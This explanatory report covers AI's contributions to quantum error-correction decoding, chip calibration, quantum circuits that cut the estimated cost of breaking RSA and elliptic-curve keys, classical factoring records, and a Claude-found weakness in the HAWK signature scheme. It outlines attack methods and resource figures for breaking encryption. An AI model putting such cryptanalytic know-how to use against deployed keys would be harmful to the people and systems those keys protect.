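1. Each measuring qubit checks a small group of neighbouring data qubits. Half of the checks look for flips between 0 and 1, and the other half for changes of sign.
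2. The control system compares each result with the one from the previous cycle. A change counts as an alarm.
3. A program called a decoder, running on an ordinary computer, takes the pattern of alarms and works out whether errors have changed the logical qubit.
4. If they have, the control system corrects the result before any operation that depends on it.

The checks make errors too, so an alarm may be false, and the decoder has to consider many cycles together. Many combinations of errors also produce the same alarms, but the decoder only needs to determine whether the logical value has flipped, not which combination occurred. The code's distance, d, is the smallest number of errors that can change the logical qubit without setting off an alarm.

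A larger code can survive more errors, but it also has more qubits in which errors can occur. The three-qubit code with perfect checks, for example, fails if two or more qubits flip, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³ if each flips with probability p. At p = 1%, the code fails about 0.03% of the time, far less often than a single qubit. At p = 60%, it fails 65% of the time, more often than a single qubit. The break-even point, or threshold, is 50% in this idealised case. With faulty checks it is much lower, roughly 1% for the surface code.

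Below the threshold, each increase of the code distance by two divides the logical error rate by about the same factor, Λ. If Λ is 2, ten such increases reduce errors about a thousandfold, but if Λ is 1, a larger code does not reduce them at all. Λ depends on both the qubits and the decoder, since a decoder that misinterprets the alarms adds logical errors.

The decoder must also be fast. A superconducting machine completes a cycle in about a microsecond (µs), and a slower decoder falls further behind with each cycle. Suppose the decoder needs 2 µs per cycle and has 100 cycles of data to clear before the next operation. That takes 200 µs, during which another 200 cycles of data arrive. Clearing those takes 400 µs, and each wait is twice as long as the last. The twentieth wait would last nearly two minutes and the thirtieth about 30 hours.

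### AlphaQubit

*Learning to Decode the Surface Code with a Recurrent, Transformer-Based Neural Network* (Bausch, Senior and colleagues, 2023) described the decoder now known as AlphaQubit, from Google DeepMind and Google's quantum laboratory. *Nature* published the work in 2024. AlphaQubit keeps a list of numbers for each check and updates all the lists after every cycle, using the same kind of network as a language model. After the last cycle, it estimates the probability that the logical qubit has flipped.

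A network like this needs far more examples than a quantum processor can easily supply. The team fitted a noise model to measurements from Google's Sycamore chip and used it to generate two billion simulated examples for training AlphaQubit. They then trained it further on 19,880 real runs and used another 5,120 to choose the best version, which they tested on the other half of the experimental data.

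The main alternatives to AlphaQubit were two human-designed methods. Matching decoders pair up alarms by finding the most likely chains of errors between them, which is fast but approximate. A tensor-network decoder adds up the probabilities of many possible errors, which is more accurate but slow, and it held the accuracy record on this data set. AlphaQubit's logical error rate per cycle was 2.901% at distance 3, compared with 3.028% for the tensor network, and 2.748% at distance 5, compared with 2.915%. These rates are about 4% and 6% lower, and AlphaQubit's lead over the matching decoders was larger. Before the team trained it on the real runs and combined several networks, AlphaQubit was only about as accurate as the tensor network.

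The improvement made little difference on Sycamore. The distance-3 code uses 17 physical qubits and the distance-5 code uses 49, yet the larger code had only about 5% fewer errors (Λ = 1.056). For later Google hardware, *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) gives a Λ of 2.18 with AlphaQubit and 2.04 with a matching decoder that accounts for correlated errors.

AlphaQubit is good at handling noise that is hard to describe in advance. A superconducting qubit sometimes leaks into a state that is neither 0 nor 1, and neighbouring qubits can disturb each other. In simulations at distance 7, adding a small amount of leakage raised AlphaQubit's error rate by about 30%, and that of a matching decoder with no information about leakage by 60% to 80%. AlphaQubit can also use the strength of the original measurement signal, which shows how certain each reading is, instead of just a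 0 or 1. At distance 11 it made about 20% fewer errors than the matching decoder, but it needed ten billion training examples to do so. It remained accurate over 100,000 simulated cycles after training on runs of at most 25 cycles.

All the Sycamore runs were memory experiments, in which the machine stores a logical qubit but does no calculation with it. AlphaQubit decoded them only after they had finished. It took about 24 µs per cycle, more than twenty times too long for a superconducting machine. Larger codes take even longer to decode, because the network compares every check with every other. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) explains that the number of checks grows as d² and the number of comparisons as d⁴, so doubling the distance means about sixteen times as much work.

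### Neural decoders at real-time speed

Google's AlphaQubit 2, which Senior and colleagues introduced in December 2025, handles several cycles at once and does most of the expensive comparisons in parallel. A smaller version decodes a distance-11 surface code in under 1 µs per cycle on one of Google's commercial AI chips. It makes about twice as many errors as the full version but fewer than any other decoder the team tested that could keep up. For larger codes the choice is still between speed and accuracy:

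| Version of AlphaQubit 2 | Code distance | Time per cycle | Simulated logical errors per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11 | Under 1 µs | 3.7 in a million |
| Full | 11 | About six times as long | 1.9 in a million |
| Small | 23 | 6 µs | Too many to be useful |
| Full | 23 | 30 µs | 0.7 in ten billion |

Only the full version at distance 23 reaches the error rate needed for factoring, and it is thirty times too slow. The simulations also assume qubits that improve on today's by about as much as Willow improved on its predecessor, Sycamore. On recorded data from Willow, at distances up to 7, both versions made fewer errors than the best human-designed decoder in the comparison. Senior and colleagues expect simpler arithmetic, better software and custom chips to close the speed gap by the time anyone builds a distance-23 code. That seems plausible for a thirtyfold gap, though they haven't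 closed it yet.

A decoder must keep up with the data and also deliver its last answer quickly when the next operation depends on it. AlphaQubit 2 takes up to 500 µs to deliver that answer, and its designers had not yet tried to shorten the delay. At 500 µs each, a billion waits in a row would take nearly six days. Special-purpose hardware can be much faster. *Machine-learning decoders for fusion-based quantum computing in real time* (2026) reports a delay of 10.1 µs for a neural decoder on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. At that speed, a billion waits would take less than three hours. That decoder is for machines that compute with light, so the two delays are not directly comparable.

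Decoders can also gain speed by dividing the stream of alarms into sections and decoding them in parallel. AlphaQubit cannot easily do this because it gives one answer for a whole experiment. *Learning to Decode in Parallel* (2026) trains a network to give an answer for each section, and these answers can be combined directly. The network was trained on codes up to distance 7. On a single AI chip, it would be fast enough for distance 25, but that does not establish its accuracy at that size.

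AI may help more where human-designed decoders are weak. The colour code, an alternative to the surface code, makes some logical operations easier and may need fewer physical qubits, but it is hard to decode. The small version of AlphaQubit 2 is the first decoder to handle it in real time up to distance 9. Chromobius, the fastest earlier decoder, manages this only at distance 3 and makes more errors. NVIDIA reports that its neural network for the colour code gives about 348 times fewer errors than Chromobius at distance 31 and runs 7.3 times faster. However, NVIDIA is describing its own product, and Chromobius is a weak standard of accuracy because its designers built it for speed. Even so, neural decoders could save more qubits by making the colour code practical than by slightly improving results on the surface code.

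Real-time decoding now also works during calculations. In *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, Ur Rehman (2026) reported on 2 December that the company Quantinuum had run an error-corrected calculation on its Helios machine while NVIDIA graphics processors decoded the alarms. Graphics processors are the usual hardware for AI, but a decoder that runs on them need not use machine learning. Helios also uses trapped ions, whose cycles take far longer than those of superconducting qubits.

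Decoding speed may not be much of an obstacle for such slow machines. *IonQ's Real-Time Decoder Runs on a Single Laptop CPU* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an IonQ test in which twelve laptop processor cores kept pace with a simulated ion-trap machine of 408 logical qubits. The full AlphaQubit 2 is also fast enough for ion and neutral-atom machines, whose cycles last about a millisecond, because it decodes each cycle in less than 100 µs for codes up to distance 27. The need for a faster decoder is greatest in superconducting machines, where NVIDIA, IBM and the US laboratory Fermilab plan to put graphics processors beside IBM's quantum computers. *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes* (Rojas, 2026) reports this plan and NVIDIA's claim of a decoding algorithm up to 13,000 times faster than existing methods.

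### IBM's AI agents and the decoder chip

AI can also design the hardware on which a decoder runs. Ivezic reported in *AI Chip Design* (October 2026) that IBM's AI agents had cut the estimated latency of a quantum decoder (the delay before it gives its answer) 52-fold, at a cost of $26. The agents' designs are still too slow for real-time decoding, and the 52-fold figure is an estimate, not a measurement on a chip attached to a quantum computer.

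A 52-fold improvement also means little without knowing the starting point. Agents can improve a crude first design far more easily than one that specialists have already refined. IBM's researchers had themselves produced a fast decoder, Relay-BP, in 2025. It uses belief propagation, a method that repeatedly updates the estimated probability of an error on each qubit until the estimates agree with the alarms. Sometimes the estimates never settle, so Relay-BP tries again, weighting earlier estimates differently each time. The Quantum Insider's *IBM Reports Decoder Could Push Quantum Computing Toward Fault Tolerance* (2025) reports a gain in accuracy of up to tenfold over earlier methods.

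Engineers have since fitted a simplified version onto an FPGA. They replaced multiplication with simpler operations and stored numbers in as few as four bits, which caused slightly more errors, according to *Dithered Belief Propagation for Real-Time Quantum Memory Decoding* (2026). *Hierarchical Decoding for Quantum Error Correction* (2026) gives an estimated average of 480 nanoseconds for a batch of twelve cycles, in tests with artificial alarms. A design would have to start at about 25 microseconds to match that after a 52-fold improvement.

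The simplified decoder still has plenty of room for improvement, because it treats bit flips and sign flips separately and so loses information about errors that combine the two. Decoding them together takes about eight times as many variables and at least six bits of precision, and such a circuit is hard to fit on a current FPGA. If agents can explore many layouts for a few dollars each, they might find one that fits.

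An earlier IBM study, *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), suggests what agents contribute to this kind of work. It tested general-purpose coding agents with no special training in hardware on twelve hardware design problems. The agents split each design into parts and improved the parts separately, and a program chose promising combinations that would fit on the chip. The best final design often came from a combination that the program had not ranked first, so it was worth developing several. The agents regularly rediscovered techniques that hardware engineers already use, which makes them a cheap source of skilled engineering that can be valuable even without new ideas.

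AI systems also search for new error-correcting codes. IBM does this with OpenEvolve, a language-model search system, according to NAND Research. *OmniQEC* (2026) describes a system that proposes codes and judges them by how well they would work as real circuits. The system's main bottleneck is checking candidates in detailed simulations, so a better language model would speed up only part of the search.

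### Keeping qubits in tune

Good calibration prevents some of the errors that a decoder would otherwise have to deal with after they occur. Engineers have to set the frequency, strength and timing of the pulses that control each qubit, and the best settings drift. They usually stop the machine to retune it, which is a serious drawback for a calculation that lasts days.

In November 2025 Volodymyr Sivak and colleagues at Google reported a way to retune a superconducting processor while error correction continues. Their reinforcement-learning program made small changes to the control settings and learned by trial and error which changes led to fewer detected errors. When the team deliberately introduced drift, the retuning made the logical error rate 3.5 times more stable. The program also improved on settings that conventional calibration and human experts had already tuned. In simulations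 of codes up to distance 15, larger codes did not take longer to tune.

This is stronger evidence that AI can help with hardware than a faster decoder design is, because the team measured the effect on working qubits. But the processor was small, and tuning can't repair a badly made qubit. Language models are starting to run experiments too. A project at TU Delft connects Anthropic's Claude directly to quantum hardware so that it can carry out experiments by itself. The project classes automated experiment design as an emerging use of AI, and code-writing and circuit optimisation as already feasible.

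### How much time AI could save

The value of a better decoder depends on how many physical qubits it saves. The logical error rate falls roughly as Λ^(−d/2), where d is the code distance, so the distance needed for a given error rate is proportional to 1/log Λ. The number of physical qubits grows as the square of the distance. On Google's later hardware, Λ was 2.04 with the matching decoder and 2.18 with AlphaQubit. If that advantage held for larger codes, AlphaQubit would save about 16% of the qubits. Given the uncertainty in AlphaQubit's result alone, the saving could be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

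Better qubits would save much more. Senior and colleagues expect Λ to exceed 5 at the noise level they assume for future hardware. By the same calculation, raising Λ from 2.04 to 5 would save about 80% of the qubits. AI can help with calibration and chip design, but engineers still have to build the better qubits.

A distance-23 surface code uses 1,057 physical qubits for one logical qubit, ten times as many as the Willow chip has, and breaking encryption takes many logical qubits at once. IBM (2026) plans to pass 1,000 physical qubits in 2027, and its codes need fewer of them per logical qubit than the surface code does. Building much larger machines requires factories that can make large numbers of nearly identical qubits. Superconducting chips also need refrigerators that hold them close to absolute zero, and wiring that can control every qubit without letting in too much heat. A $26 design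 run does not remove the cost of these factories and refrigerators. IBM has committed $10 billion to quantum computing and announced a foundry, according to NAND Research.

AI could still reduce the number of failed attempts. Wenting He notes that AI-assisted simulation may shorten the cycle of designing and testing hardware. A laboratory that needs three generations of chips instead of five would save years, even if each generation took just as long to manufacture. But if fabrication, cooling and assembly take up half of the remaining time, AI would only halve the schedule even if it made all the other work instantaneous.

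None of these experiments measured how much sooner a company would finish a large quantum computer. The closest evidence is a remark by Rebecca Krauthamer, who heads the security company QuSecure, about IBM's decoder running on ordinary AMD chips. She told TechNewsWorld that "it sounds like it's a year ahead of schedule in terms of error correction". But she was giving an outsider's impression of one component, her company sells protection against quantum computers, and IBM's researchers developed the algorithm that ran on those chips.

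## The falling cost of breaking RSA and elliptic-curve keys

Researchers have repeatedly reduced the resources needed to break encryption, without any improvement in hardware, by finding ways to run Shor's algorithm on a smaller quantum computer or in fewer steps. PostQuantum, a website about quantum security, cites an early estimate that breaking RSA-2048, the common form of RSA with a 2,048-bit public number, would take a billion physical qubits. The estimate had fallen to 20 million by 2019 and to under a million by 2025, and some designs from 2026 need fewer than 100,000. People found nearly all of these improvements, though AI began to contribute in 2026, mainly by reducing the number of operations.

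Analysts can estimate the resources an attack needs before choosing hardware by counting the Toffoli gates and the largest number of logical qubits in use at once. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and circuits for arithmetic rely heavily on it. It is resource-intensive because most error-correction schemes cannot perform it directly and have to prepare special quantum states each time. To convert these counts into physical qubits and hours, analysts have to assume an error rate, a speed and an error-correcting code.

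### From 20 million qubits to one million

Most of the work in factoring is calculating the remainders of powers, the second step in the example of factoring 15. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, did this by multiplying full 2,048-bit numbers. They saved gates by looking up precomputed results in tables and using a version of the algorithm with shorter exponents. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with errors in 0.1% of gates and an error-correction cycle of one microsecond. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, count about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney and Ekerå's circuit.

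Arithmetic on such long numbers seemed to need two to three logical qubits for every bit of the key. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher cut the requirement to about 1,730 logical qubits, according to PostQuantum's *RSA-2048 Within Reach of 1730 Qubits. Or is it?* They replaced each long number with its remainders after division by many small primes. For example, 23 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other number below 105 leaves the same three. To multiply two numbers, one multiplies their remainders for each prime separately. A quantum computer can therefore work with one prime at a time, reuse the same qubits for the next, and add each contribution to a short running total. The total is approximate, but Shor's algorithm needs only an output that repeats with the right period.

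In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) reduced the number of gates more than a hundredfold from the first version of this method, to 6.4 billion Toffoli gates with about 1,400 logical qubits. Gidney kept the 2019 hardware assumptions but used two newer error-correction techniques. Magic-state cultivation produces the special states for Toffoli gates in much less space, and the yoked surface code packs idle logical qubits more tightly by adding checks that several of them share.

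Between the 2019 and 2025 estimates, the number of logical qubits fell by a factor of about 4.3 and the number of physical qubits by about 20. Better error correction and layout account for the remaining factor of nearly 5. The smaller machine is also much slower. The 2019 design would use 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, while the 2025 design would use at most a million qubits for at most a week, or up to 168 million qubit-hours. Most of the reduction in qubits therefore comes from running a smaller machine for longer. The smaller design still makes an attack more plausible, since a government could wait a week for an important key but might never be able to build a machine with 20 million qubits.

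### Designs with fewer than 100,000 qubits

The next large reductions came from replacing the surface code or the qubits themselves. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster et al., 2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could factor an RSA-2048 number at the same 0.1% error rate and one-microsecond cycle. The design uses quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which fit many logical qubits into one block. But the checks involve qubits that are far apart, which are hard to connect on a flat chip.

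A study reported in November 2026 gives an even lower figure, using a different kind of qubit. The French company Alice & Bob estimates that 22,593 of its "cat qubits" could factor an RSA-2048 number in 3.14 days, as Farkas (2026) reports in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*. A cat qubit stores its state in light trapped in a tiny superconducting box. Adding photons makes flips between 0 and 1 exponentially rarer, while sign errors increase only in proportion to the number of photons.

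Error correction can then concentrate on sign errors. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (Gouzien, Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that uses a repetition code, which places its data qubits in a line instead of a square grid. At a code distance of 23, for example, a line has 23 data qubits, compared with 529 in a grid. The design would need 126,133 cat qubits and nine hours to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key.

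The three-day estimate depends on cat qubits working at this scale and on flips between 0 and 1 staying as rare as the design requires. It also rests on its own assumptions about error correction, as Farkas notes, so the fortyfold drop from Gidney's million qubits comes mostly from a change of hardware. This design can also run faster with more qubits, and ten linked machines with 610,530 cat qubits in total would finish in 1.25 hours.

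Lasers can hold and move neutral atoms, which makes the long-distance connections of LDPC codes easier. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Cain and colleagues that 10,000 atomic qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key, and that about 26,000 could do it within days by doing more work in parallel.

| Year | Key | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware and assumed errors |
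|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, 0.1% per gate |
| 2023 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 126,133 | 9 hours | Cat qubits, flips between 0 and 1 very rare |
| 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Superconducting grid, 0.1% per gate |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Superconducting grid, 0.1% per gate |
| 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | Days | Movable neutral atoms, LDPC codes |
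| Late 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits, flips between 0 and 1 very rare |
| Late 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 29,588 | 61.8 minutes | Cat qubits, flips between 0 and 1 very rare |

A design that uses few processor qubits can also require a long runtime and a large memory. In 2021 Gouzien and Sangouard proposed factoring an RSA-2048 number with only 13,436 processor qubits. According to PostQuantum's *RSA-2048 Cracked in 177 Days With ~13K Processing Qubits?* (2021), the calculation would take 177 days and need a quantum memory able to hold about 430 million qubits' worth of states. Nobody has built such a memory.

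### Google's secret circuit and the public competition

Google's March 2026 estimate in the table is for secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use to authorise payments. The basic operation on such a curve is point addition, which combines two points to give a third, and a private key is in effect the number of times the owner has repeated this addition. A quantum attack performs a few dozen point additions on superpositions of points, so a circuit that needs fewer computing resources for each addition reduces the resources needed for the whole attack.

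Google withheld its circuit to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a circuit exists and passes certain tests without revealing it. About two months later, Schrottenloher published an open design with roughly 10% fewer Toffoli gates and 1.5% more qubits than Google's, according to PostQuantum. Gidney, a member of the Google team, explained on a blog that the most important technique, a compact way to multiply, had already appeared in the team's earlier paper on decoded quantum interferometry. Elliptic-curve circuits consist of the same adders, multipliers and lookup tables as other quantum circuits, so researchers cannot easily keep improvements to them secret while publishing other work in the field.

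Google did release its testing software, which turned out to be useful for AI. An ordinary computer generally can't check a quantum circuit of more than about 40 qubits. Circuits for arithmetic are an exception, as Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*. The gates in these circuits turn each definite input into one definite output and at most change the sign or phase of its amplitude. The checker therefore needs only one bit per qubit and a record of the phase, and can quickly follow a single input through millions of gates.

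The checker cannot test every possible input, so it uses a sample. If a circuit fails on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 10,240 random tests without a failure is less than 1 in 2^128. The software derives the test inputs from the submitted file, so a designer cannot tailor the circuit to them in advance. In the real attack the inputs are in superposition, and rare failures slightly disturb the whole state. Khattar and colleagues prove that if a fraction ε of inputs fail, the output is within 2√ε of the correct state, on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.02%, that is about 0.03. An attacker can accept such errors because they can easily recognise a wrong key and run the machine again.

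In a public competition called ECDSA.Fail, a reliable automatic score let people who knew little about quantum computing take part by directing AI coding agents, and more than a hundred did. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates in one point addition. By 26 July 2026 the participants had reduced it from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, with a circuit that used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates. That was about half the 2.993 billion achieved by the best specialists, at Google. The 86% fall from the competition's starting circuit is less informative, because that circuit was far worse than Google's.

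Even the factor of two slightly overstates the improvement, because one of the two points in the competition was an ordinary known number, while in the full attack the machine has to select it from a table in superposition. Long and colleagues, who took part in or organised the competition, adapted the winning circuit to do this. Their version needed 1,162 qubits and 1.68 million gates, and gave the right answer on 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. After allowing for retries, its score is 1.961 billion, about a third below Google's, though the comparison is approximate because the counting rules differ. A later entry lowered the competition score to 1.259 billion.

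The agents combined published methods, including a way of running Euclid's algorithm that researchers had already adapted for quantum circuits, and people often chose the direction of the search. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents complemented human judgment. The agents contributed mainly by trying and testing a great many changes, some of which specialists might not have had time to pursue.

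### Claude's 53-hour search

In October 2026, Anthropic and Harvard University published *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI model Claude Mythos 5 worked with much less direction on eight design tasks from chemistry, optimisation, physics and number theory. In seven of them, Claude's circuits used fewer Toffoli gates and fewer qubits than the best previous ones. In the eighth, elliptic-curve point addition, Claude found a new design for the most resource-intensive part.

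That part is modular inversion, the equivalent of taking a reciprocal when numbers wrap around at a fixed limit. If the limit is 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 7. Ordinary computers can find inverses with the divsteps method, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. It repeats a simple step hundreds of times, and each step takes one of several branches depending on the current numbers.

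Branches are a problem for a quantum computer because it has to be able to reverse its computation. Otherwise, leftover intermediate values stay entangled with the answer and spoil the interference the algorithm relies on. Suppose a rule halves even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones. A result of 4 could have come from 8 or 5, so the computer needs a record of which branch it took. Claude's circuit runs 533 rounds of divsteps, so recording even one bit per round would take 533 qubits.

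Claude found that the numbers left after a step are often enough to work out which branch led to them. Its circuit recovers the branch when that takes little computation and otherwise records it. According to a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, Claude's first rules worked only on small examples. Claude then derived new algebraic relations, tested the resulting formula numerically and wrote a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

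The search took about 53 hours. Claude wrote programs that generated circuits, a separate program tested and scored them, and Claude used the errors and scores to revise its designs. People chose the tasks, wrote the initial instructions and sometimes asked Claude to explore more widely. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026) says Claude worked "largely on its own", which seems fair for the search itself. But choosing a problem with a precise score was a large human contribution, and so was the divsteps method.

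The 17-fold saving reported in the press is in Toffoli gates, and it compares one of Claude's circuits with the most compact earlier design, which uses fewer qubits. Claude's circuit needs 12% more. The public results list a circuit with 935 qubits and 4,006,673 Toffoli gates, according to a Taiwanese report by 林 (2026), *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*. The earlier design is very probably an 835-qubit circuit by Luo and colleagues, mentioned by Long and colleagues, because 935 is 12% more than 835. Very compact circuits use an extreme number of gates to save qubits, so it is easier to achieve a large saving in gates when comparing against them.

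Under ECDSA.Fail's scoring rule, where lower is better, Claude's 935-qubit circuit scores about 3.75 billion. That is a quarter worse than Google's secret circuit and two and a half times the competition's best score in July. The tasks differ in detail, and Claude produced other versions that balance qubits and gates differently. The new method is valuable mainly for machines that are short of qubits, and it did not reduce the overall resources needed to break encryption 17-fold relative to the best known attack.

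The figure of 19 qubits comes from another of the eight tasks, one unrelated to encryption. The task was a decoder for decoded quantum interferometry, an optimisation algorithm. After 403 million simulations, Claude found that the circuit almost always had to store only one unusual intermediate value. It therefore reserved 19 qubits for that value instead of the hundreds needed in the worst case, and accepted that about one run in 10,000 would fail.

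The computer checks were thorough but do not prove the whole circuit correct. For point addition, the testing program ran 100,000 random inputs and allowed up to 20 failures. It checked the answer, the phase and whether every temporary qubit had returned to zero. The Lean proof covers the mathematics of recovering the branches and shows that 590 rounds are always enough. The circuit stops after 533 because few inputs need more, and those that do count towards its allowed failures. The proof does not cover the complete circuit or its gate count, but the code and tests are public. No quantum computer has run the circuit.

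### AI and the gate count for RSA-2048

Li and colleagues, working in Beijing, extended this approach to the whole calculation for factoring an RSA-2048 number. In Gidney's 2025 design, the machine looks up precomputed values in a table separately for each of about 20,000 small primes. Their language-model search produced circuits that share each lookup among as many as 24 primes. A shared lookup would normally need space for all the results at once, so the circuits pass the results one after another through the same set of qubits. Other changes more than halved the resources needed for one division stage.

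Their most efficient circuit has 2,433 logical qubits and about 978 million Toffoli gates, while Gidney's 1,435-qubit version has 6.4 billion gates. The product of qubits and gates, the measure used in the elliptic-curve competition, is 70% lower than for the best version of Gidney's method. Sharma and Lau, working at about the same time, shared lookups among up to eight primes and reduced the same product by roughly 42%, so part of the improvement was within reach of another team.

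Random tests were not enough to check this circuit because some of its running sums are in registers that could overflow about once in ten billion cases, so a sample would almost never contain an overflow. Li and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the probability of overflow. They also tested representative circuits for all of the small primes. They did not give a new estimate of the number of physical qubits needed. A circuit with more logical qubits and fewer gates is likely to shorten the attack more than it shrinks the machine.

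### Factoring records without quantum hardware

AI has also helped people factor larger numbers on ordinary computers. The public record for an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026 Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin coding agent, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. PostQuantum's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. The agents sped up a known method and did not discover a new one.

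That method is the number field sieve. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. For 91, two such squares are 100 and 9. They differ by 91, so 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For a large number, finding such squares means collecting a huge quantity of smaller relations, then solving an enormous system of equations to combine them. Many processors can share the collecting, which is why idle graphics processors were so useful.

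For a large number N, the amount of work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

By this formula, an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. A 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one, which is consistent with Weis's warning that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break keys of that length. A 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much work as an 896-bit one. Even if AI made the software a thousand times faster, factoring it would still take 35 million times as much computing as the 896-bit record. Ordinary computers would need a fundamentally better algorithm to break RSA-2048, and nothing in the September records suggests one.

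### From an estimate to a working machine

Each estimate assumes a machine that nobody has built. When Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* appeared in 2025, the million-qubit design needed the fewest qubits under Google's hardware assumptions, but quantum computers with suitable error rates had only 100 to 1,000 physical qubits. Better circuits don't add qubits to existing machines, and builders would still have to keep every part of a much larger machine within the assumed error rate continuously for hours or days.

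The small qubit counts in the circuit papers are easy to misread because they refer to logical qubits. At 1,057 physical qubits each, as in a distance-23 surface code, Claude's 935 logical qubits would require almost a million physical qubits. Denser codes could reduce this considerably, but a processor with 1,000 physical qubits would still be far too small.

AI has so far made a modest contribution to reducing the resources needed to break these keys. Human researchers cut the estimate for RSA-2048 from a billion physical qubits to under a million, a factor of more than a thousand, and the later drop to about 23,000 comes largely from assuming the machine uses cat qubits. The best AI-assisted result for RSA-2048 reduces the product of logical qubits and gates by a factor of 3.3. If that whole saving carried over to the hardware, a one-week attack would take about two days on a machine of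 the same size. For elliptic curves, the comparable gain over Google's circuit is between a third and a half.

These gains came within months, however, and much of the work required little specialist knowledge. More gains are likely wherever an ordinary computer can check the results quickly. There is less room to reduce the number of logical qubits. Chevignard and colleagues' method needs about half as many logical qubits as the key has bits, or 1,024 for RSA-2048, plus some working space. Li and colleagues' smallest circuit already uses just 1,306, so removing all the working space would save only about a fifth.

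## HAWK and the lattice papers: AI finds weaknesses in quantum-resistant encryption

The methods meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves depend on newer mathematical problems, which fewer people have tried to solve. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. An attacker could exploit the weakness with ordinary computers. In November the company published a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on.

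### HAWK's unused symmetry

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for additional signature schemes that could resist quantum computers. HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine candidates that reached the third round in May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). Its main attraction was efficiency.

HAWK's private key is in effect a set of vectors with whole-number coordinates, and the public key reveals only their lengths and the angles between them. Suppose the private vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results gives 5 for the first vector with itself, 2 for the second with itself and 3 for the two together. The public key would contain 5, 2 and 3, and an attacker would have to find whole-number vectors that produce them. Trial and error works in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of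 the two proposed versions, uses 1,024.

To keep keys short, HAWK groups the coordinates into polynomials and applies the rule x^n = −1, where n is 512 in HAWK-512. This rule creates symmetries, one of which replaces x with −x and so turns 3 + 5x + 2x² into 3 − 5x + 2x². Since n is even, (−x)^n equals x^n, so the replacement obeys the rule and is compatible with addition and multiplication.

In 2025 two researchers, van Gent and Pulles, proved that a suitable symmetry would let an attacker halve the size of the problem, but they knew of none for HAWK. Earlier attacks on this type of problem had used a different symmetry, complex conjugation. Mythos found that replacing x with −x works. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes the attack, which has three stages:

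1. The attacker uses the symmetry and the public key to calculate a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as the original.
2. A known method finds the shortest vector in this lattice by solving smaller problems, each with n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that is 257.
3. Van Gent and Pulles's method turns the result into a key that can sign messages.

The time needed to find a shortest vector grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the reduction saves an enormous amount of work. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a drop from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. PostQuantum notes that these figures are not in the technical paper's table of operation counts. For one main step, that table gives a drop from 2^62 to 2^38 under one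 way of counting, a factor of about 17 million, and from 2^74 to 2^52 under another, a factor of about 4 million. Either way, the attack is practical at this size, having recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges in a few hours on one server.

The attack is still impractical against the versions of HAWK proposed for real use. The number of elementary logic operations needed to recover a key falls from 2^150 to at most 2^108 for HAWK-512, and from 2^288 to at most 2^182 for HAWK-1024. A less cautious estimation method from HAWK's own specification gives about 2^81 and 2^147. These exponents are close to half the original ones, which is roughly what Anthropic means when it says that the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. Carrying out 2^81 operations would still be difficult, but NIST expects even its lowest security level to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key.

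### Sixty hours and $100,000

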